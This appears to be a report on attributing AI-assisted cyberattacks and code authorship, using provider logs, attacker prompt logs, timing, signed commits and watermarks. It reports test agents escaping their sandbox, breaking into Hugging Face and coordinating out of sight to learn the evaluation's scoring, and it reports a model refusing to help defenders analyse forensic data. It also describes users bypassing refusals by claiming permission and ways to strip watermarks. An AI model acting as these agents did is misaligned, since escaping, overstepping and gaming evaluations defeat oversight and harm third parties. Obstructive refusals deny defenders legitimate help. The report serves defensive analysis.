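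Even in that case, the logs were not enough. Anthropic found the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. The operators had done most of their planning before sending Claude any requests. Anthropic also says it can't see what happens to such material after publication, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data.

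Account details are easy to falsify. Anthropic found people who hid by using foreign phone numbers, switching between accounts and masking their internet addresses. What users type may also be false. One group of data thieves said it could control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which Anthropic reports only as a claim. A person's requests over several months are harder to fake than account details, but investigators still need to check them against events outside the log.

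### Logs on the attacker's own computer

Coding tools also save logs of prompts on the user's computer. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyses a large collection of these logs for Cisco Talos. The logs came from attackers' machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

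The Talos team found people writing malicious software, people expanding criminal campaigns, and many people looking for security flaws, some of them for the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. A log can be hard to interpret because somebody who plans to report a flaw and somebody who plans to exploit it may ask a model for the same help. Most users who met resistance told the model that they had permission, and it usually complied, so a statement of good intentions in a log is very weak evidence.

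Prompt logs show a person's skill better than finished software does, because they show which ideas the person supplied. Novices in the collection built malicious tools that worked, but they could do little to improve them. Experts got far more out of the same kinds of model.

Researchers outside the AI companies can read these files, and one computer may hold logs from several companies' tools. In one case, Biasini watched an attacker give up on a restricted model and switch to an uncensored version, which did the work. The first model's provider would have had records only from before the switch.

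However, a prompt log is an ordinary file, so its owner can delete it, edit it or plant a false one. The Talos collection also leaves out attackers who were careful with their files. Even with a log, an investigator still needs to establish who was using the computer.

### Clues in malware, servers and habits

Investigators without either kind of log have to use indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it fails |
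|---|---|---|
| A prompt or API key inside malware that contacts a model | The provider, and the account that pays | The attacker may have stolen the key |
| Servers and domains | Which programs or websites belong together | Attackers rent servers briefly or take over other people's |
| Choice of targets | Whose interests the work serves | Several groups may want the same information |
| Language | Where the operator may come from | A model can write in a language the operator doesn't know |
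| Working hours | The operator's likely time zone | Agents can work at any hour |

Malware that gets instructions from a model while it runs often contains a key for accessing that model, and only the provider can match the key to an account. A name in the code is much weaker evidence, because anyone could have typed it. When Project Ire, an AI agent that analyses malware for Microsoft, examined a program that named a threat actor in plain text, it declined to attribute the program.

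Code and servers can lead an investigator to different conclusions. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote, compares five sets of malicious files that included decoy documents about euro policy and Moldovan public finance. Each set contacted a different server, but the programs were the same, so the code connected them. Two of the decoys carried signed labels from OpenAI showing that ChatGPT had made them. From the labels, an investigator can learn which company to ask for records, but not who asked for the documents.

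In another of Anthropic's cases, shared infrastructure linked about 70 news websites in some 20 languages that had looked independent of one another. Their domains were registered from France within a ten-week period. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. The person an operator works for may not appear in any log.

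### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic assigns a number to each group it finds misusing AI. One of them, GTG-20006, spied on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

Most of what is publicly known about how the group worked comes from Anthropic's records. The group's agents kept rebuilding any malware that security products detected until none of them flagged it. The human operator stepped in mostly to revise the written instructions that the agents followed. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz".

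Constant rebuilding weakens attribution from code, but if the group uses a hosted model, every rebuild also adds requests to the provider's logs.

The records alone did not establish the group's identity. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), which provides much of the outside evidence, describes a campaign in which attackers tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues to steal passwords and install malware. It attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers a branch of Midnight Blizzard.

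Microsoft's reasons for linking the attackers to Midnight Blizzard include technical similarities to another branch of the group that it had tracked through 2025, how the attackers copied email, their use of messaging apps to approach victims, and their choice of victims. It doesn't cite coding style as evidence of who they were. Microsoft suspected that the author of one malicious script had used AI because the script had detailed comments and consistent coding standards, but any group's AI-written code could have those features.

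The techniques alone did not clearly identify who was responsible. According to SecurityWeek, the security company ReliaQuest, which was the first to report part of the campaign, noticed similarities to an operation by APT28, a different group linked to Russia, but did not clearly attribute the campaign to anyone. Microsoft also acknowledges the resemblance.

The best-supported conclusion is that a group working for Russian intelligence used Claude to run and maintain its tools. The public evidence doesn't identify the person behind "JackPoterz".

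### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of attackers that it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. Each cluster had its own tools and ways of working, so comparing their code might well have separated them. Anthropic connected them by their methods and objectives.

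This is weaker evidence than a shared private tool would be, because many criminals steal data and demand money for it. It is therefore right to call the link to ShinyHunters "suspected". The evidence that particular accounts took part in thefts may be much stronger.

The best leads to an individual came from carelessness with servers. A French-speaking operator who used the name "frkoo" and two other aliases exposed the address of a working server, several access codes for Telegram bots, and a proxy with its password. The operator also registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic thinks the domain was branding for a shop that sold stolen payment-card records and was not meant to trick the public.

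Each mistake gives the authorities another company to ask, such as the server host or domain registrar. None of these mistakes depends on whether the operator or Claude wrote the code.

### The students in Hunan

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. They targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

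Anthropic does not explain how it learned this. Somebody may have used the same account for attacks and for job applications, which would put the information in the provider's logs. Malware would be very unlikely to contain it. Anthropic's write-up describes the group's malware but doesn't compare the code with that of any known group, so Anthropic probably identified the group from logs and other information about the users.

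The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the operation to two students. But Anthropic said only that two of the operators were students, and it did not describe the others in the group.

The case also shows why working hours are becoming less useful for identifying people. The group had 13 agents that collected documents on a schedule, and other agents kept looking for flaws in security products while their owners were away. Plotting this activity by the hour would mostly have shown when the software ran, rather than when its owners worked.

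It is less clear whom the students were working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the documents the operators collected matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. But Anthropic names no government agency, and the operators focused their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Either state contractors or ambitious students trying to get hired might behave this way.

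### Separating a person from an agent in the 3AM attack

In September 2026 an attacker broke into a school in Britain and then reached others. The attacker was an affiliate of 3AM, meaning a criminal who uses ransomware that another group supplies. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes Bitdefender's attempt to work out which parts of the attack a person had carried out.

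Apart from the encryption program, the attacker used tools already built into Windows and a few public ones, so there was very little original code to examine. Some commands looked like a model's work. One had settings that did not match the documentation for the school's backup software, a typical mistake for a model working from memory, and some scripts came in numbered revisions.

The timing of the attacker's commands was more revealing. On September 13 the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried again with one small change 49 seconds after that, then completely rewrote the command for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it, but across nine retries the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command had changed.

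A new task took minutes to begin. Just before the retries on September 13, the commands were simpler and came two to 16 minutes apart. Bitdefender infers that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

Nine retries are a small sample. An attacker with several prepared versions of a command could also have pasted them in at a steady pace. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model was involved, where it ran, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the school's network.

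The method separates a person's actions from an agent's without identifying either. An analyst might still use it to help identify the person by looking at the times of day of only those actions that followed long pauses. That would remove some of the distortion that agents introduce into the person's apparent working hours, but it would take many more actions than one attack provides.

### When records point to the wrong person, or to nobody

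A stolen API key makes an attacker's requests look like a customer's. Anthropic lists this as one of three benefits to the thief, along with free computing power and the money from selling the key. In one intrusion, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who traced the requests only to the account would have suspected the customer whose key was stolen.

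Another attacker, a French-speaking activist, used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations. The activist's software rotated between keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' ordinary use. Anthropic still concluded that one person was responsible. It doesn't give its method, but similar requests about the same targets under several customers' names would be a strong sign of a single attacker.

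Resellers cause a similar problem. The Next Web reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its own model Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive data, including working login details linked to a Russian defence agency. The people who wrote the requests had no account with Anthropic and may not have known that Claude was answering.

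People can also be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to what it said was Claude but sent its customers' requests to another model. One of those customers could sincerely tell the police that Claude had written a program, and Anthropic would have no record of it.

When someone runs an open-weight model locally, no provider has logs of its use. A project may depend on a hosted model at one stage and a local model at another. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant worked with the country's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's Claude account did not stop it. Anthropic could learn from its logs how the consultant built the system, but not whom its users went on to watch.

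When an attacker uses several hosted models, the evidence is split between companies. One Russian-speaking group stole keys to several providers' models from a single AI business. Each provider could see only the requests that reached its own model, and one of them might have seen only an ordinary programming task. Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the hotel Wi-Fi investigation, which suggests that companies can combine at least some of this evidence.

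### Can outsiders check what a provider reports?

People outside an AI company can't normally inspect its logs. This lack of access became a public dispute in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations with little human involvement. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

*AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), a post on Schneier's security blog, quoted the announcement, and readers argued about it in the comments. Several dismissed it as marketing. One summarised a critic's complaint that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the attack on their own networks. Without those traces, outsiders could confirm neither the attack nor who was behind it.

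The same reader pointed out that, according to Anthropic, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools instead of custom malware. The company therefore had few distinctive programs to publish. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because attackers also need servers, whose addresses a company can publish.

Anthropic says it publishes these cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public has. A provider also has good reasons to keep its logs private. They contain data about customers and victims, and a full account of how it detects misuse would help others avoid detection. These reasons would apply even if the provider's attribution were wrong.

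Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more to check, including server addresses, domains and the names of malicious programs. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely welcomed the report and that it gave defenders more detail than similar reports from OpenAI. Martin also notes that Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the company identifies the people behind an account.

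ReversingLabs, a company that collects and analyses malware, had identified the GTG-20006 malware weeks before Anthropic's report. Within 25 days, it received five builds of a small program that fetches other malware. Each build had a different hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. A looser comparison showed that the five were versions of two programs.

This supports Anthropic's account of a group that kept rebuilding its tools. ReversingLabs says its data can't show whether AI did the rebuilding, and a programmer could easily produce five builds in 25 days by hand.

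Outside evidence shows that the malware in the GTG-20006 case existed, and several companies observed the hotel campaign. Microsoft's own tracking supports the link to Midnight Blizzard, but Microsoft worked with Anthropic, so the two attributions are not fully independent. Anthropic's description of what its model did is the hardest part to check. Microsoft says it saw the attackers use AI for a significant part of their operations, but only someone with access to the logs could confirm the details.

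David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, defended the report. He argued that the public knew about these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them, and that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewarded or required it. He has a point, but a rule that required only publication would not let outsiders check the findings. An independent investigator with access to the logs could check them.

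### An attack that nobody ordered

Something close to that happened after a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed. According to Biasini, the agents escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working systems while pursuing their objective.

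Hugging Face had forensic data from its own side of the attack, but its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse it. Cisco Talos cites this refusal as an example of safety rules hindering defenders. Forensic data of this kind can show what an intruder did but reveals little about why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Investigators normally have to infer an attacker's motive from the choice of targets, but here they could examine the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. Written reasoning isn't always complete, which is one reason to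 compare it with what the agents did.

In this case, the attack is simple to attribute to a model and its developer but harder to attribute to a person, because nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI designed the test, chose the safeguards and started the agents, and those decisions made the attack possible.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The allegation concerns what the company should have prevented, so it doesn't depend on finding a person who ordered the attack.

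Future victims may not be able to tell whether a criminal sent the agents or the agents exceeded their instructions, because the agents could run the same commands on the same servers in either case. To find out, an investigator would need to see the operator's original request, which the operator or the model's provider usually holds.

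## Records of origin: signatures, commit labels and watermarks

Provider logs rarely leave the company that holds them, so most people who examine a program can't use them. A tool or a person can attach some of the same information to the code when they write it. With this provenance record, an analyst doesn't have to infer the code's origin from style or timing. Once the labels were gone, Horikawa and colleagues' best detector was right about only a third of the commits it flagged. They want the makers of coding agents to record attribution at the time of the commit, because later detection can't recover a signature that somebody removed.

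| Record | Who creates it | What it shows | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | The agent, or anyone who types it | Somebody or something credited an agent | Anyone who writes or rewrites the message |
| Signed agent commit | The service that runs the agent | That service made the commit | Anyone who copies the code into a new commit |
| Line-level record | A tool on the developer's computer | Which lines the tool observed an agent writing | The developer, or a merge that goes wrong |
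| Signed build | Whoever releases the file, or a build service | Which key signed the file and, with a build record, how the service made it | Anyone who passes the file on without it |
| Watermark | The model's provider, during generation | The code probably came from a marked model | Anyone who rewrites enough of the code |

### Labels that users can switch off

By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a "Co-Authored-By" trailer that names a model. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, this is the model in use at the time of the commit. If one model writes 500 lines and the user switches to another before committing, the trailer names only the second. When Claude Code can't match the model to any Claude model, for instance because the user has connected another company's, the trailer reads "Claude Code". The trailer is therefore better evidence that Claude Code was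 used than of which model wrote the code.

Users can replace the trailer with any text, leave it empty or turn off all attribution with one setting. They can also tell Claude in a project's instruction file how to credit its work, and the software gives that instruction priority over its default. An employer can override these choices and fix the wording for all its staff, because Anthropic ranks the settings that an organisation manages above any file that a developer controls. But those settings govern only the commits that Claude Code makes, and a developer can still commit the agent's code by hand.

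Other products have changed their defaults repeatedly. Commits made with Codex looked like any person's until early 2026, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*. This probably helps explain why Khosravani and Mockus found so few of them. When the AI code editor Cursor began naming itself as co-author, one user objected in a forum post, *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, and warned that people would move to Claude Code. Cursor now lets users and administrators turn the trailer off.

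Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, had the opposite problem. After a change in March 2026, it credited Copilot in commits by developers who had not used it, including some who had disabled its chat features, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Counts of Copilot's trailers from that spring therefore include some commits made without Copilot.

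A missing trailer therefore gives almost no evidence about whether an agent wrote the code. A trailer that is present is usually accurate, since few people gain by falsely crediting an agent, but anyone can type one.

### Accounts and signed commits

Git, the program that records commits, accepts whatever author name its user enters, so an agent's account name on a commit can be faked, even though it looks like better evidence than a trailer. In safnet's *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer copied the author details from a real Copilot commit and attached them to a new one. GitHub displayed the new commit as Copilot's. The only clue was a missing "Verified" badge, but Copilot's agent did not sign its commits at the time, so its genuine commits lacked the badge too.

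A digital signature closes this gap. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the commit makes the check fail. Copilot's cloud agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

GitHub also records who started the work, listing Copilot as the commit's author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. A trailer links to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Of the records in the table, this one comes closest to identifying the operator, but it only identifies an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using.

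The signature shows that the agent's service made the commit, but not that the agent wrote the code, since a person could have given it finished code to commit. If someone pastes the same lines into their own commit, the new commit has no trace of Copilot. A squash merge also discards the original signatures.

### Records for each line

Commits often mix an agent's lines with a person's, and a trailer can't show which lines came from which. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed standard format for recording this. Each record lists files and, for each file, the conversations that contributed to it and the line ranges each one produced. A contributor can be marked as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and the record may name the model and link to the conversation.

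Suppose a record marks lines 42 to 67 of a file as AI-written, and a colleague later inserts five lines near the top. To find the origin of the current line 55, a tool would take three steps.

1. It asks git which commit last changed line 55, and what number the line had then. The answer is line 50 of the agent's commit.
2. It finds the record for that commit and file.
3. It looks for the range that contains line 50, which is 42 to 67, so the line is the agent's.

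If the colleague had run a formatter that changed the line, git would return the formatting commit in step 1, and the search would stop there. A record can include a hash of each range to follow code that moves, but reformatting also changes the hash. The specification leaves storage to each tool. Its only guidance on merges, and on rebases, which replace existing commits with rewritten ones, is that different solutions will probably emerge.

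The format has no field for the operator's name and doesn't require a signature. A record can mark a contributor as human without identifying the person, so an investigator has to combine the record with the commit's author or follow the link to the conversation, which leads to the provider's logs.

Agent Trace is still a draft. It was at version 0.1.0 in January 2026 and remained there in late November. con/serve's *Git AI* lists Cursor, Cognition (which makes Devin), Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules as backers, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In April, *Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, rated the specification "Assess", meaning worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams. Independent programmers have built tools based on the idea. One, agent-trace, follows the specification for Cursor and Claude Code. Another, agentdiff, signs its records and keeps an excerpt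 of the prompt, so its records are one of the few places where an operator's own words might be stored with the code.

Git AI is an open-source extension to git that takes a checkpoint each time the code changes hands and attributes the changes since the last checkpoint to a person or an agent, according to Thoughtworks' *Git AI* (2026). Agents mark their own lines, so the tool doesn't have to guess from style, and the project calls detecting AI code an "anti-pattern". The results go into git notes, text stored next to a commit without altering it. An ordinary copy of a repository leaves the notes out, so outsiders won't see them unless they know to ask for them.

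Git AI's *Changelog* shows how much work it takes to keep such records accurate. When Copilot's command-line tool and the Codex desktop application renamed their editing tools, and Cursor introduced a new one, Git AI silently stopped tracking the edits. Squash merges and rebases dropped records or attached them to the wrong commits. On repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes were lost because too many people were writing at once. One bug counted lines between two AI edits as human.

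The developers have fixed these faults, but when a tool fails to observe an agent, it leaves the agent's lines unmarked or credits them to a person. Counts based on these records will therefore tend to understate how much code agents wrote.

There seem to be no public figures for how many projects keep line-level records. Git AI's repository had about 2,900 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) in November 2026, which suggests that developers are interested but is weak evidence of use. OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) says the aim was to measure what Codex is worth to OpenAI's customers. Git AI also covers competitors' agents, so OpenAI now runs a tool that counts its rivals' output as well as its own. Nothing suggests that the counts are biased, but customers who compare products will want to be able to check them.

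### What a signed release proves

Other signatures cover finished software. In early 2024, for example, releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include, contained a hidden backdoor. An engineer, Andres Freund, found it in March after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slow. A maintainer known as Jia Tan had created and signed both releases. The signatures were valid, but they tied the files only to Jia Tan's key, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

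Three newer systems add information about how someone made the file. in-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps in producing software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and grades how hard it is to falsify. Sigstore handles the signing, by issuing a short-lived key to whoever proves control of an account and entering the signature in a public log. If the xz project had built release 5.6.1 with all three, the record would have contained roughly this:

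| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| File | The release archive, identified by its hash |
| Source | The project's repository and the exact commit |
| Process | The build script |
| Builder | The service that ran the script |
| Signer | The account or build service behind the key |

A user would compute the file's hash, check the signature and compare the source and builder with the ones they expected. These checks could have made the attack harder, because part of the malicious code was only in the release archive, and a service that built the archive from the public repository would have left it out. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data, and would have passed every check.

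If a coding agent had written every line of the release, the hash, source, process, builder and signer would be the same as if a person had typed the identical text, because none of the fields records who or what wrote the code.

AIIR, a tool that issues signed receipts for commits, makes the same distinction. It uses SLSA's kind of record for how someone built a file and its own for whether a person, an AI-assisted person or a bot produced the change. The signature prevents anyone from altering the statement later, but it doesn't make the statement true. If a developer declares an agent's work as their own, the receipt preserves the false declaration.

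### Watermarks in the choice of words

A watermark is part of the code itself, so it doesn't depend on a separate label. The best-known method comes from a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A model writes one token at a time and usually has several reasonable candidates for the next one. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest, and makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing.

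Somebody with the key can repeat the divisions and count. Let *T* be the number of tokens scored, *g* the number that were favoured and *γ* the share expected by chance. Unmarked text would contain about *γT* favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

z = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

If *γ* = 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2. If 26 of 40 are favoured, z = (26 − 20) / 3.16 = 1.9. The share is 65% in both cases, but unmarked text would reach the first result less than once in 60,000 tries and the second about once in 25. An investigator who flagged every 40-token file with 26 or more favoured tokens would wrongly flag about 40 of every 1,000 unmarked files. The five-line `cnt` function from the earlier style example has 41 words and symbols, so it is roughly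 the second case.

Besides the problem of short length, code often leaves little choice about what comes next. A prose writer can often choose between "big" and "large". In code, the symbol after `for (int i = 0; i` is nearly always `<`, and once a variable has a name, the program has to keep using it. At these points watermarking software can't favour one symbol over another without breaking the program. Guo and colleagues cite the same two properties, rigid syntax and low entropy (few real choices), as the reason statistical detectors designed for prose work badly on code.

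The cost can be calculated. Let *q* be the share of tokens where the model has a real choice, and suppose that at those points it picks a favoured token 80% of the time. Everywhere else, half the tokens are favoured by luck. The expected score is then

z = 0.6 × *q* × √*T*

If every token were a free choice, 200 tokens would give an average z of 8.5. If only one token in four were a free choice, they would give 2.1, and reaching a z of 4 would take about 710 tokens instead of 44. The 80% and the one in four are invented, but in general, cutting the share of free choices to a quarter of its previous value raises the required length 16-fold.

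One remedy, proposed in *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee et al., 2023), is to leave out the forced tokens, marking and scoring only those where the model was uncertain. In the example, scoring only the 50 free tokens out of 200 would raise the average z from 2.1 to 4.2. But the detector needs the model or a good substitute to work out which tokens were free.

Guo and colleagues describe two other kinds of mark: patterns of Unicode characters and redundant structures in the syntax tree. Neither depends on ordinary word choice. But a tool that normalises characters could probably erase the first, and an optimising compiler would delete much of the second.

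Suresh and colleagues tested several watermarks in *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) and found that simple changes that leave a program's behaviour intact, such as renaming variables or inserting unused code, could erase them. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, each token determines which tokens are favoured next, so renaming a variable can change whether both the name and the token after it count as favoured, everywhere the name appears. People also rename variables for reasons unrelated to watermarks, and an agent can do it across a whole project from one instruction.

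Even an intact watermark identifies the model's provider, not the operator. A provider could give each account its own mark, but singling out one of 235,000 users takes about 18 bits, and short code has little room for them when a mark is already hard to detect there. Watermarking also requires control over generation, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermarking step out.

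### What the law and projects require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, so an older coding tool may have a later deadline than a new one.

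The article doesn't mention source code, but code is text in the ordinary sense, so a cautious provider would assume that the duty covers it. However, the Act's preamble bases the duty on the risks of misinformation, fraud and impersonation, which ordinary code, such as a sorting function, rarely poses. The article also exempts tools that assist with standard editing, which could cover autocompletion but doesn't seem to fit an agent that writes a whole program.

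A third limit, which may matter more in practice, is that providers have to make their marks robust only as far as this is technically feasible. Given the arithmetic above, they have a good argument that robust watermarks aren't feasible for short pieces of code. The preamble also accepts metadata, cryptographic proof and logging, so signed commits or line-level records might satisfy a regulator where a watermark would fail. The duty falls on the system's provider, so a developer who deletes a trailer from a commit doesn't obviously break it.

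Open-source projects set their own rules for contributors. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" trailer that names the agent and the model version. Agents must not add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, because only a person can certify this. The two lines separately record what helped to write the change and who is responsible for it, two facts that stylometry tends to conflate.

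The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of projects, reserves authorship tags for people. Under its guidance on "Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags, a person who selected, edited and integrated code that an AI tool drafted is the author. The guidance cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 US appeals court decision that only a human can be an author under copyright law. Claude Code's default trailer conflicts with this rule because it tags a model as co-author. Differences between projects in their "Co-authored-by" lines could therefore reflect different legal opinions.

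Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, announced in 2025 that it would decline them. Under a ban, an honest label gets the contribution rejected, so contributors who use AI anyway have a reason to hide it. Asking only for disclosure probably produces better records.

### Cooperative users and attackers

These records work for people who want to keep them. A company can require signed commits, standardize the trailer's wording and install a line-level tool on every computer. If a security flaw later turns up in code from one model, the company's engineers can search for other code that model wrote.

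Inside such a company, missing records can also help reviewers find unauthorized changes. Suppose agents make 10,000 commits a month and the tool loses the record for 1% of them. If an insider adds one unrecorded change, reviewers can look for it among about 101 commits instead of 10,001. Most of the 101 would be ordinary commits whose records were lost, so a missing record would justify a closer check but not an accusation. This check would probably miss an insider who had an approved agent make the change, because the tool would usually record it.

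Outside attackers have no reason to keep records, and usually have few to remove. Commit messages and notes stay in the attacker's own repository when the malware is distributed, and compilation removes the comments and variable names that might have carried part of a watermark. Any evidence investigators find was left by accident, such as the helper files on the VoidLink developer's server or OpenAI's signed labels on the decoy documents about Moldovan finance.

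Attackers can also plant false records. Typing a "Co-Authored-By" line that names a particular model takes far less effort than forging the header in Olympic Destroyer, and it could send investigators to a provider that has no logs of the work. Signed records resist this kind of forgery as long as the key is safe, but an attacker who steals a developer's account or key can produce records under the developer's name that pass every check.
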